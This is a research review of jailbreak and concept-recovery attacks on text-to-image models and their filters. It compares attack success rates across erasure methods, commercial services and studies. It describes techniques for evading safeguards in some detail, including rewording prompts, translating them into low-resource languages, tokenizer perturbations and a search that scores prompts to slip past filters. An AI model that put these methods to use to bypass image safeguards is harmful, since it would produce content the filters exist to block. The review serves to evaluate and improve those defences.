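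where $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $\alpha$ now sets how much of it the sampler removes, $\epsilon$ is new random noise and $\eta$ is its strength. The idea is that an erased model may steer away from churches along its usual path but still finish one if chance pushes the latent close enough. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings and kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the concept.

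An ordinary sampler that adds some randomness at each step recovers part of what the noise probe does. With that sampler, the UCE model drew the erased concept 16.9% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the noise probe. For ESD-u the figures were 13.0% and 27.7%. Testing plain prompts with a deterministic sampler can therefore make an erasure look more complete than it would be for a user with a different sampler. Some of the probe's remaining gain probably comes from picking the best of 24 images, but in one example it recovered a church that both optimised attacks had failed to recover.

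The high percentages in the inpainting column are much weaker evidence of recovery than they seem. The covered square measures 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, so the model receives about four fifths of the picture. The classifier then judges the whole image, including the part that Lu and colleagues supplied, so a church with its tower and roof intact may still count as a church whatever the model paints in the middle. They also measured the CLIP score inside the square alone, which is a better test. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO, a difference between the methods that the percentages hardly show.

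Finishing a half-made image is a more informative test than inpainting. The half-made image carries information about the concept, as the starting latent does in TINA, but this doesn't seem to be enough to make every model finish it as a church. Models edited with gradient ascent finished the object only 3.2% of the time after ten steps, compared with 62.1% for UCE. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) cites inpainting and completion together as evidence that many erasure methods leave traces of the concept, but the completion results support that much better than the inpainting percentages do.

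### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues offer two accounts of what erasure does to a model. Under avoidance, the model can still generate pictures of dogs, but the prompt "a dog" no longer produces them. Under destruction, pictures of dogs become unlikely whatever the prompt. In terms of the guidance formula, avoidance roughly corresponds to changing the bracket, the part the prompt adds, while destruction also changes what the model predicts without a prompt.

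If a method steers the model away from dogs without removing the concept, an attacker who gets around the word "dog" should be able to recover it by several routes. UCE and both versions of ESD fit this description, since learned words, noise and partly generated images all brought the concept back. A method that destroys the concept should block every route, but may also damage similar concepts. Gradient ascent comes closest to this.

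The images that edited models generate in place of an erased concept provide some separate evidence. Lu and colleagues generated 25 images per concept at increasing strengths of erasure and tracked their CLIP embeddings. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one nearby substitute, while ESD models produced varied images, much like those a model generates without a prompt. We would expect this if ESD had removed the prompt's influence and left the rest of the model unchanged, although Lu and colleagues concede that this kind of avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

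Two methods don't fit neatly under either "avoidance" or "destruction". Task-vector models resisted learned words, yet one of them filled in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. STEREO held the success rate to 3.7% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 6.3% for learned words, but the rate rose to 21.2% when the original model had run the first ten steps. Avoidance and destruction are probably better treated as the ends of a scale, and a method's position on it can depend on the test used.

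The more robust erasure methods also did more damage to the model's ability to draw unrelated objects. A classifier recognised 78.0% of the original model's images of the ten objects. For unrelated objects, the rate was 75.0% after UCE, 52.8% after STEREO and 52.2% after gradient ascent. Lu and colleagues had already cut gradient ascent to 60 training steps, and to 10 for two of the objects, to limit the damage. The gradient-ascent models kept about two thirds of their ability to draw other things but almost none of their ability to draw the target, which suggests that the method removed the concept rather than just damaging the model as a whole.

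Kim and colleagues found a narrower kind of damage, to things that usually appear alongside the erased concept. After nudity was erased, they asked each model for pictures of a person and checked whether CLIP ranked "person" above 80 unrelated labels. It did so for 97% of the original model's images, 89% of ESD's, 36% of AdvUnlearn's and 11% of STEREO's. When Van Gogh's style was erased, the rate for stars fell from 89% to 31% with STEREO. The trade-off is avoidable, since ReCARE kept the person in 94% of images and no optimised text attack succeeded against it. Even so, a low attack success rate should be read alongside a test of what else the model can no longer draw.

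### Text, learned words and starting noise

All of Lu and colleagues' attacks need either the weights or control of the sampling process. *M-ErasureBench*, published in December 2025, adds a text-only attack, Ring-A-Bell, and varies what the attacker has access to. It tests ESD, UCE and Receler (which trains against adversarial prompts) on ten everyday concepts such as dogs, ships and trucks, with 150 prompts for each. It measures the share of images in which an object detector finds the erased concept. For the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, that share was 96.1% with plain prompts and 95.0% with Ring-A-Bell.

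| Input | Model used to prepare it | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | Text encoder only | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned word | The erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned word | Unedited model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned word from slightly altered pictures | Unedited model | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
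| Starting latent, empty prompt | The erased model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Starting latent, empty prompt | Unedited model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

The learned word is much more effective when the attacker can use the target's weights to learn it. When the attacker had to learn it on the unedited model, its success rate against ESD fell from 91.1% to 41.2%, well below the 66.7% that Ring-A-Bell reached with ordinary text. Against UCE, the two attacks performed about equally. So an attacker without the weights gains little from being able to insert a vector, unless they also use a trick such as first adding faint noise to the example pictures, which raised the success rate against ESD to 74.0%. The benchmark's explanation is that the noise makes the learned word drift in meaning, presumably away from the inputs that the erasure covers.

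Text-only attacks can understate what a protected model can still generate, as they did with Receler. After Receler erased dogs, a plain prompt and a Ring-A-Bell prompt each produced a dog in 2% of images, and a word learned on the unedited model did so in 1.3%. A word learned on the Receler model itself produced a dog in 92% of images.

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) interprets the benchmark as showing that many erasure methods that withstand text prompts fail when the attacker has stronger access. The learned-word results support this. The starting-latent results call for more caution because the benchmark computes the latents by ordinary DDIM inversion, which appeared to recover Van Gogh's style from an untrained network almost half the time in the control for TINA+.

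Against UCE, the attack worked about equally well whether the attacker computed the latent on the erased model (94.9%) or the unedited one (95.2%). UCE changes only how the model uses text, so with an empty prompt the two models are probably almost the same. Against ESD, latents from the unedited model did much worse, as expected if ESD also changes how the denoiser behaves without a prompt.

The benchmark also prepared latents with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the target. Compared with using version 1.4, this raised the rate for ESD (to 89.9%) and Receler (to 90.5%) but lowered it for UCE (to 78.1%), although the benchmark's text reports that version 1.5 worked consistently better.

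### Text-only and white-box attacks side by side

For a closed service, the comparison that matters most is between attacks that produce ordinary text prompts without using the target's weights and those that produce them using the weights. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an erasure method of the same name, makes this comparison for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

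| Protected model | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion (text) | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 59.5 | 55.2 | 100 |
| ESD | 13.9 | 11.0 | 78.8 |
| UCE | 10.1 | 37.8 | 87.3 |
| MACE | 8.8 | 5.4 | 72.8 |
| DUO | 20.3 | 35.9 | 64.4 |
| SAFREE | 22.8 | 37.8 | 85.6 |
| RACE | 0.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.2 | 0.0 | 16.9 |
| EraseFlow | 0.0 | 0.6 | 33.9 |

In these figures, the white-box attack succeeds more often against every protected model, usually by a wide margin. RACE stopped every Ring-A-Bell prompt, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it half the time. However, the Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded only 59.5% of the time even on the unedited model, so many of them were weak before any erasure.

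The number of attempts could explain much of the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' control, random tokens with 40 attempts got past ESD for more than half of the prompts. An attacker who can query a service repeatedly also benefits from more attempts, even without access to the model's weights.

Other studies find a much smaller gap. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion XL with nudity erased. Against ESD, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 81.3% of the time, UnlearnDiffAtk 85.6% and P4D 89.4%. Against STEREO, the most robust of the older methods tested, the rates were 64.7%, 70.2% and 77.1%. The three attacks ranked in the same order against every erasure method tested, so access to the weights helped, but only by about 2 to 12 points.

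In their test with ten objects erased at once, the erasure mostly failed, which left little for the attacks to recover. Ring-A-Bell's 84.7% against ESD is therefore not evidence of a strong attack, since plain prompts still produced the objects 77.8% of the time. Against STEREO, Ring-A-Bell did slightly worse than plain prompts, 68.2% to 72.2%.

Deng and colleagues also gave the erased models a partly generated image to finish, much as Lu and colleagues did. In this test, the models erased with older methods all retained most of what they needed to draw the concept, even those erased with STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which were both designed to resist attack. Deng and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance to the attacks tried so far doesn't show that the concept is gone. They note that their evidence comes from only one test of this kind and three text attacks.

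In tests by Kim and colleagues, the white-box text attack had no advantage over the black-box one. For nudity in ESD, the white-box UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 3.7% of the time and the black-box Ring-A-Bell 6.5%. The learned word succeeded 53.4% of the time against ESD and 61.8% against MACE. The latter is higher than its 56.8% rate on the unedited model.

A learned word isn't always the strongest attack. For Van Gogh's style, the text attack UnlearnDiffAtk beat it on six of the ten older erasure methods that Kim and colleagues tested. This may have little to do with erasure, since the text attack also scored higher on the unedited model, at 84.0% to the learned word's 64.4%. The word was learned from six pictures, which were perhaps too few to capture the style. For the tench, a word learned from 30 pictures scored 94.8% against ESD, while the text attack scored 40.0%.

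In most tests, attacks that fit free vectors to the erased model recover the most. Among attacks that produce a text prompt, access to the model's weights seems to help, but the advantage varies too much between tests for any single figure to be credible.

### Why rates from different papers can't be ranked

Three of these studies ran the same two attacks on ESD with nudity erased, and their results differ widely. Rates are in percent.

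| Study | Generator | Unedited, Ring-A-Bell | Unedited, UnlearnDiffAtk | ESD, Ring-A-Bell | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumba and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59.5 | 100 | 13.9 | 78.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 56.5 | 39.5 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Deng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | 98.4 | 96.8 | 81.3 | 85.6 |

From the last column alone, ESD could seem to fail nearly always or work nearly always, depending on the study. The first two studies disagree even though they used the same generator. Dividing each success rate by the rate for the unedited model doesn't reconcile them, because ESD then cuts UnlearnDiffAtk's success by about a fifth in one study and by nine tenths in the other.

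The detector is one reason. Both studies used NudeNet, but Kusumba and colleagues set its threshold at 0.6, while Kim and colleagues set it at 0.75 and counted only four kinds of exposed body part. M-ErasureBench counts an object found anywhere in the picture, while Lu and colleagues require it to be the classifier's first choice, so an image of a small dog in a large field could pass the first test but fail the second.

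The prompts also differ, sometimes within one paper. In Kim and colleagues' results, AdvUnlearn produced nudity in 23.6% of images with no attack but only 1.2% under UnlearnDiffAtk. An attack should raise that rate, so the two figures most likely come from different sets of prompts. Some sets are also small. Kusumba and colleagues used 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, so the 13.9% for ESD represents 11 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 23%. That interval is too wide to distinguish ESD from UCE, which had 8 successes.

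An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) introduces a text attack called RECORD and varies the length of its prompts. For Van Gogh's style in ESD, the success rate was 26.2% with 16 tokens, 40.0% with 32 and 64.0% with 64. For garbage trucks in AdvUnlearn, however, the rate fell from 63.8% to 50.0% with longer prompts. Kim and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell with 75 tokens, although the attack's inventors had found that 16 tokens worked much better than 77 for nudity in ESD. That choice may partly explain the low rates Kim and colleagues reported for Ring-A-Bell.

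The defence's settings can also differ between studies. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps, while its inventors used 1,000, so the two groups attacked different models under the same name. The attack may also be a reconstruction. Jiang and colleagues had to rebuild Reason2Attack, which uses a language model to write the prompts, from the description in its paper because its developers had not released the code. A poor result for a rebuilt attack could be due to the original method or the reconstruction.

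## How far does each kind of attack reach into commercial image services?

A closed image service accepts text and sometimes an uploaded picture. A text-only attack needs only text, so an attacker can try it on the service directly. An attacker can use a white-box method only by finding a prompt on an open model and then trying it on the closed one. P4D's prompts worked less than a third of the time on Midjourney in early 2024, and less than a tenth of the time on DALL·E 3. Concept inversion and TINA can't be used on such a service at all, because it doesn't accept a learned vector or a starting latent as input.

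With open weights, by contrast, an attacker can download the model and run every attack described so far. Hardly anyone would need to, since users can delete the filters and often go back to the weights from before any erasure.

Some attackers will still prefer a closed service. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) points out that DALL·E and Midjourney require less technical skill than open models and no expensive hardware, and that their more realistic images can do more harm.

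### Midjourney and DALL·E, 2023 to 2025

Ba, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *SurrogatePrompt*, describe what they believed to be the first prompt attacks on Midjourney. The company had recently replaced its list of forbidden words with an AI moderator that assesses words in context. The attack rewrites the risky part of a blocked prompt so that it passes the moderator but still produces much the same image. It succeeded 88% of the time for violent scenes with political figures and 54.3% for gore. Ba and colleagues had no access to Midjourney's weights, but part of their method used one of the service's optional settings, so it wasn't purely text-only. They reported the problem to Midjourney in August 2023, and the company acknowledged it. Midjourney has since released several new versions, so these rates describe only the earlier service.

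Ba and colleagues also found that earlier methods that worked on DALL·E 2 failed on Midjourney. They suggest that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 are both vulnerable to odd strings of tokens because both use CLIP, and that a generator with a different text encoder wouldn't be. This was a guess, because Midjourney had not published its encoder. The Ring-A-Bell tests of the same year only weakly support it, since the prompts for nudity needed many manual changes on Midjourney but even more on DALL·E 2.

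Villa and colleagues studied DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. They took 42 prompts from earlier attack papers, wrote three versions of each with different openings, and translated these into 27 languages, which gave 3,402 prompts. DALL·E 3 returned an image for 1,750 of them, or 51%. That figure is only a bypass rate, and many of the images may have been harmless.

OpenAI had not published the design of its filters, so Villa and colleagues inferred it from which prompts each model rejected and how long each rejection took. DALL·E 2 rejected certain words within a quarter of a second, which suggests a word list. It rejected altered spellings of the same words more slowly, so a second check probably followed the list. Villa and colleagues think this check may have compared embeddings, but they couldn't confirm it.

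In DALL·E 3, a language model first expands the prompt and can refuse it. Most refusals came within five seconds, before an image could have been ready. A smaller group came after about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than most finished images, which suggests that a filter also checks the image after it is generated. DALL·E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and later accepted the identical prompt, probably because the language model rewrote it differently each time. Varying rewrites and an image filter would both help explain the low re-use rate of CRACK's prompts on DALL·E 3.

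DALL·E 3 accepts some prompts that DALL·E 2 refuses, so its safeguards are not simply DALL·E 2's with more layers. Of 84 prompts that Villa and colleagues sent to both systems, DALL·E 3 refused 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted, and accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 refused. They then took 100 of the most harmful-looking rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had turned into images and gave them to DALL·E 2, which refused 23.

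Neither system seemed to use OpenAI's public moderation tool, which scores text for several kinds of harm. The tool flagged 363 of the 3,402 prompts, but DALL·E 3 still made images for 19 of those. Tests of moderation tools therefore may not show how well a company's own image service blocks harmful prompts. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, OpenAI's tool caught 44% of harmful or adversarial prompts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. Google's tool caught 76% but wrongly flagged nearly 10%.

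DALL·E 3's rewriting step worked as a safeguard even for prompts that were not refused. Villa and colleagues scored the accepted English prompts with the moderation tool before and after rewriting, and the median score fell by 84%. An attacker could get past every filter and still receive a much milder picture than the one they had described.

DALL·E 3's protection was weaker in some languages than in English. It accepted 33 English prompts, apparently out of 126, or 26%, compared with 51% of prompts across all languages. Acceptance tended to be higher in languages with little text on the web, though it varied widely among them. In one of these languages, the accepted prompts produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful images as the English ones. The likely cause is that developers do most safety training in English. Villa and colleagues suggest translating every prompt into a well-covered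 language before checking it.

### Harmful text inside pictures

Newer generators can draw whole paragraphs of readable text, so an otherwise harmless picture can contain harmful writing. For example, a picture of a classroom whiteboard could include instructions for a crime. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) call an attack that produces such a picture an "inscriptive jailbreak" and one that produces nudity or gore a "depictive" jailbreak.

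Harmful pictures and harmful text within images need different tests. A nude or violent picture only has to roughly resemble what the attacker wanted, and an ordinary image classifier can recognise it. Harmful text has to be legible, complete and accurate, and a classifier trained on nudity or gore isn't trained to detect it. The success of a text attack also depends partly on how well the generator draws letters, since a model that can only garble them won't produce readable harmful text even without a filter.

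In April 2026, Ying and colleagues tested five closed and two open models with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 from MaliciousInstruct, two collections that researchers normally use to test chatbots. Besides asking directly, they tried seven attacks, including SneakyPrompt and their own method, ETCH. ETCH disguises the request and leaves the image model to compose the harmful text, which never appears in the prompt. The table gives success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

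| Model | AdvBench: direct | AdvBench: SneakyPrompt | AdvBench: ETCH | MaliciousInstruct: direct | MaliciousInstruct: SneakyPrompt | MaliciousInstruct: ETCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 30 | 30 | 62 | 24 | 26 | 62 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 | 30 | 70 | 21 | 24 | 68 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 24 | 30 | 44 | 21 | 20 | 58 |
| GPT Image 1 | 26 | 28 | 42 | 19 | 21 | 53 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 34 | 36 | 76 | 28 | 33 | 77 |
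| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 34 | 36 | 82 | 27 | 29 | 91 |
| Qwen-Image | 32 | 38 | 62 | 25 | 30 | 71 |

The direct requests are the most important column here because they show how much an attack adds. On AdvBench, SneakyPrompt succeeded 28% to 38% of the time, but direct requests succeeded 24% to 34% of the time. Averaged over the seven models, SneakyPrompt added about 3 percentage points on each collection, or one or two extra successes in 50 requests. SneakyPrompt was designed to get forbidden scenes past a filter, and its strange tokens are of little use to a model that has to write coherent sentences.

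ETCH raised the average by 33 points on AdvBench and 45 on MaliciousInstruct. It can revise a prompt twice after seeing the result, but most of its success came without revisions. It succeeded 52% of the time on Nano Banana Pro and 59% on Qwen-Image with no feedback, compared with 68% and 71% after two revisions.

The study also suggests that translating requests into other languages is a less effective attack now than it was against DALL·E 3. Translated requests had an average success rate of 30% on both collections, less than 1 percentage point above direct requests on AdvBench and about 6 points above them on MaliciousInstruct. This evidence is only indirect, because the study tested different models and a different kind of harm.

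Image filters built to detect depictive harm barely affected ETCH. When Ying and colleagues added LlavaGuard, one such filter, ETCH's success rate on Nano Banana Pro fell from 68% to 65%.

They reached HunyuanImage and Qwen-Image through the developers' online services, although both models have open weights. Their results therefore reflect the effects of any filters the developers run on those services.

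### Above 90% on four closed models

Three months later, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TYPO*, reported higher success rates for the same kind of harm on four closed models. They first tested a Gemini image model without any attack, sending it 400 AdvBench requests twice, once asking for a written answer and once for an image containing the text. The model complied 43.8 percentage points more often when they asked for an image, so its training to refuse in writing had not fully carried over to images.

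TYPO tries different ways to word a request and to present the text in the image, searching for a combination that works. GPT-5 rated each result from 0 to 5, and at least 4 counted as a success. The table again gives success rates in percent. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that other researchers designed for chatbots, and StrongREJECT is a second collection of harmful requests.

| Collection and model | Direct request | SneakyPrompt | AutoDAN-Turbo | TYPO |
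|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench: GPT-Image-2 | 0 | 13 | 83 | 95 |
| AdvBench: Nano Banana Pro | 12 | 27 | 87 | 96 |
| AdvBench: Qwen-Image-2 | 10 | 27 | 76 | 93 |
| AdvBench: Seedream 5.0 Lite | 29 | 34 | 79 | 91 |
| StrongREJECT: GPT-Image-2 | 0 | 15 | 85 | 97 |
| StrongREJECT: Nano Banana Pro | 15 | 19 | 90 | 95 |
| StrongREJECT: Qwen-Image-2 | 9 | 21 | 73 | 94 |
| StrongREJECT: Seedream 5.0 Lite | 34 | 29 | 76 | 93 |

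GPT-Image-2 refused or otherwise failed every direct request, yet TYPO succeeded with 95% and 97% of them. A service can therefore look safe when tested with plain requests and still have almost no resistance to a good attack. On Seedream, about a third of the direct requests worked. On StrongREJECT, SneakyPrompt succeeded less often against Seedream than direct requests did.

The comparison slightly favors the other methods, since they get several attempts and a direct request gets one. But TYPO averaged only 2.61 queries per request on GPT-Image-2, at a cost of less than 4 cents.

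The search accounts for a modest part of the success rate. On GPT-Image-2, choosing combinations at random succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 95% for the full method, but took more than twice as many rounds. A version with no repeated attempts still reached 62%. AutoDAN-Turbo's results show that the weakness is not specific to TYPO.

Prompts that TYPO found for one model often worked unchanged on another, succeeding 57% to 68% of the time on GPT-Image-2 and 72% to 83% on the other three models. These rates are far above the 8.77% that P4D's prompts achieved on DALL·E 3 in 2024. The harms differ, but P4D's prompts are also often incoherent and fitted to one model's weights, while TYPO's are written in language that any capable model can follow.

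Xie and colleagues also tested a filter that reads the text in the generated image and passes it to a safety classifier. It stopped 91% of the attacks that used ordinary lettering, but attacks that presented the text in the most evasive way got through 81% of the time.

These two studies don't establish whether TYPO is stronger than ETCH. Both tested Nano Banana Pro on requests from AdvBench, but direct requests succeeded 26% of the time in April and 12% in July. The studies used different judges, thresholds and selections of requests, and Google may have changed its safeguards in between.

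### Prompts written by hand

There is some evidence that attackers can get images of nudity and violence without an automated method. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts by hand in five broad styles and tried them on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. Success rates ranged from 49% to 74%, and the averages for the four services ranged from 58% for Qwen to 63% for Grok.

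These rates have no baseline from direct requests, so it is unclear how much the rewording contributed. Some of the images may also have been within the rules, because services deliberately allow certain artistic and medical pictures that a nudity detector would flag.

Mustafa and colleagues compared their handwritten prompts with white-box attacks only on an early version of Stable Diffusion, an open model. Averaged over three detectors, the best handwritten style had an ASR-4 of 71.6%, only slightly below the 73.3% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises prompts with full access to the model. The other four handwritten styles averaged between 45% and 54%. The researchers didn't test the optimised prompts on the four commercial services, where those prompts would also have had to get past unfamiliar filters.

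### Services without a denoiser

A more basic obstacle to sampling-level attacks is that some current services may not use a diffusion model. The image generator that OpenAI (2025) built into GPT-4o is autoregressive, so it has no denoiser for TINA to run backwards and no noise predictions for concept arithmetic to add and subtract. An attacker might be able to exploit other sampling settings, but would need a new method and a service that exposed those settings.

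A text-only attack doesn't depend on any of this. ETCH had success rates of 42% and 53% on GPT Image 1, the version of GPT-4o's generator that OpenAI offers to developers. The new design may even make harmful text in images easier to obtain. OpenAI says the generator can use everything GPT-4o knows, which helps it draw a correct diagram but could also help it fill in dangerous instructions that are only implied in the prompt. Early Stable Diffusion couldn't reliably spell, so it could do neither.

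Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX still use diffusion, and Ying and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in drawing text to diffusion models that receive extra information about the shapes of letters. But an outsider often can't tell which design a closed service uses. For example, OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 covers the training data and safeguards but doesn't name the architecture.

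### What OpenAI reports about its own filters

OpenAI has changed its safeguards along with its image generators. The April 2026 system card *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes text classifiers that check requests before generation and image classifiers that check uploaded and finished pictures. By September, the card for Images 2.5 described checks by language models and a safety model trained to reason about a prompt's intent.

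OpenAI tested both generations on the same set of difficult prompts. The table shows how often, in percent, a forbidden image reached the user. Sunburst and Flare are the two models in Images 2.5.

| Subject | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1.64 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| Sexual content | 2.07 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Violence and gore | 1.93 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
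| Extremism | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Abuse | 2.54 | 1.69 | 2.54 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45 | 2.86 | 3.27 |

Most of the rates fell, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The percentages match only 4, 1 and 2 failures out of 193 prompts for sexual content, and 6, 7 and 8 out of 245 for wrongdoing.

These low failure rates can be consistent with TYPO's success on GPT-Image-2, which belongs to the same generation as Images 2.0, because the two tests measure different things. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, about three quarters of which led Images 2.0 to produce a harmless picture. TYPO changes its prompt after each failed attempt and stops when one succeeds. It also looks only for harmful text, whereas OpenAI's prompts cover many subjects. A failure rate of 1% or 2% on fixed prompts indicates how often users who try something once might succeed, but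 it gives no upper limit on what a persistent attacker can achieve.

OpenAI treats text inside images as a separate risk. For Images 2.5, it adapted tests of biological and cybersecurity knowledge that it normally gives to language models, and had the image models draw their reasoning and answers as pictures. Neither model reached the level OpenAI classes as "High" in either field. The company still applies the stricter biological safeguards as a precaution and checks every input and output against them. It says the image check catches about as much as the equivalent check for written answers, with similar accuracy.

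An attack that passes every filter can still have consequences for the attacker. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterward, using automated systems and human reviewers, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. Published success rates don't reflect these consequences, because researchers count an attack as finished once the image arrives.

TYPO's results predate OpenAI's Images 2.5 and Images 2.6. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026 and lists a separate system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page.

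### Does real misuse need an adversarial search?

The clearest documented case is Unstable Diffusion, an online community that uses the open-weight model Stable Diffusion to make sexual images. Its members had no filter to defeat, so they did not need to search for an attack. Ba and colleagues put its following at 46,000 in 2023, and Villa and colleagues still described it as having tens of thousands of members two years later.

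Ordinary prompts can also produce unsafe images on open models. Villa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qu and others, who collected prompts from fringe forums and art communities and ran them through four open generators. A classifier labeled 14.56% of the images unsafe. The same researchers documented that people had used image generators to make hateful variants of well-known memes and had spread them online.

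Most public evidence about closed services comes from researchers who test the filters, and their methods may differ from those of people who misuse the services. Even so, several of these tests succeeded with very little effort. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes a 2026 BBC report in which small changes to a humorous prompt led ChatGPT to produce graphic violence and sexualised images, though none of the altered prompts explicitly asked for such content. Mustafa and colleagues report that online communities often share wording that works.

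How much a search helps therefore depends on how well the service blocks undisguised requests. On Seedream 5.0 Lite, about 3 in 10 undisguised requests for harmful text succeeded. On GPT-Image-2 none did, but disguising the request worked 62% of the time without any further search.

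## Why does a prompt filter miss what the image generator understands?

A disguised request works only if its wording passes the service's checks and the generator still draws what the attacker wants.

A prompt filter can miss content that an image generator still renders because the two are usually separate networks with different training. Developers train a filter to sort prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it only has to keep information that helps with the sorting. They train the generator's text encoder, such as CLIP, to match captions with pictures, so it has to keep whatever affects how a scene looks.

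### The filter-generator discrepancy

In *Mind the Gap*, Li and colleagues call this mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy and give it a formal definition. Let $A_{\mathcal{F}}(x, c)$ be how recognisable the concept $c$ is to the filter in prompt $x$, and let $A_{\mathcal{G}}(x, c)$ be the same for the generator. Changing $x$ to $x'$ helps an attacker if

$$A_{\mathcal{F}}(x', c) \ll A_{\mathcal{F}}(x, c), \qquad A_{\mathcal{G}}(x', c) \approx A_{\mathcal{G}}(x, c)$$

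The concept must become much less recognisable to the filter and stay about as recognisable to the generator. Here are some invented numbers for a service that forbids zebras:

| Prompt | Filter's score for "zebra" | Images that show a zebra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a zebra in a field | 0.95 | 90 |
| a wild horse with black and white stripes | 0.10 | 80 |
| an animal in a field | 0.05 | 2 |
| a zebra crossing in London | 0.90 | 1 |

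The striped horse prompt gets past the filter and produces a zebra. "An animal in a field" also gets past the filter, but almost never produces a zebra. The filter also wrongly blocks the zebra crossing prompt, which would produce a picture of a road.

Li and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two differences. First, filters and generators split text into tokens differently, so changing how a word is written can make it unrecognizable to one network but still partly recognizable to the other. Second, a filter built on a language model takes account of how the words in a sentence relate to each other, but CLIP is fairly insensitive to grammar and tends to give "a dog chasing a zebra" and "a zebra chasing a dog" similar embeddings.

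To test the effect of tokens, Li and colleagues made 31 small changes to each of three sensitive words and put each altered word into ten prompts. The changes looked similar to a person, but only 20 of them should have confused the tokenizer of a small text classifier. Those 20 changed the classifier's label from unsafe to safe 63.3% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the other 11. This is good evidence for the part of the definition about the filter. The part about the generator is harder to check because nobody can directly measure how recognisable a concept is to a whole generator, so they use the similarity between CLIP embeddings as a stand-in.

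Their attack searches for prompts that satisfy both halves at once. Leaving out some penalties for lost keywords and excessive length, each candidate gets the score

$$\text{score}(x') = \begin{cases} S(x') - R(x'), & R(x') > 0.2 \\ S(x'), & R(x') \le 0.2 \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the CLIP similarity to the original prompt and $R$ is the higher of the risk scores from two public filters, one a classifier and the other a language model. A candidate with a similarity of 0.90 and a risk of 0.50 scores 0.40, while one with 0.86 and 0.15 scores 0.86. Below 0.2, a further reduction in risk earns nothing. When Li and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.1, the search produced prompts that passed the filter but no longer led to the intended content.

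### How much the attacker loses after the filter

Li and colleagues applied this search to 150 unsafe prompts, 120 of them sexual, without querying the target systems. They then tested the resulting prompts on six combinations of a prompt filter and a generator, and a smaller sample on GPT-Image-2. The table gives the share of prompts that got through and the ASR-4 according to two image detectors.

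| Prompt filter | Generator | Got through (%) | ASR-4, MHSC (%) | ASR-4, Q16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 75.33 | 50.00 | 53.33 |
| Text classifier | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.33 | 35.33 | 36.00 |
| Text classifier | Stable Diffusion XL | 75.33 | 18.67 | 32.67 |
| ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 49.33 | 32.00 | 32.67 |
| ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 49.33 | 25.33 | 22.67 |
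| ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion XL | 49.33 | 14.00 | 22.67 |
| Not public | GPT-Image-2 | 93.33 | 26.67 | 40.00 |

Averaged over the six local systems, 62.3% of the prompts passed the filter, but only 29.2% succeeded according to MHSC and 33.3% according to Q16. So about half of the prompts that passed the filter still failed, even with four images each.

The size of this loss depends on the generator and hardly at all on the filter. Measured with MHSC, about 65% of the prompts that passed either filter succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5, about half on 3.5 and about a quarter on XL. The text encoders may explain some of this, because the search used CLIP to judge whether a prompt had kept its meaning, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its embeddings from CLIP alone, whereas 3.5 also uses T5. But XL uses CLIP encoders too and had the lowest success rate, so the encoder can't be the only cause.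 The choice of detector may also explain part of the difference, since XL did about as well as 3.5 when measured with Q16.

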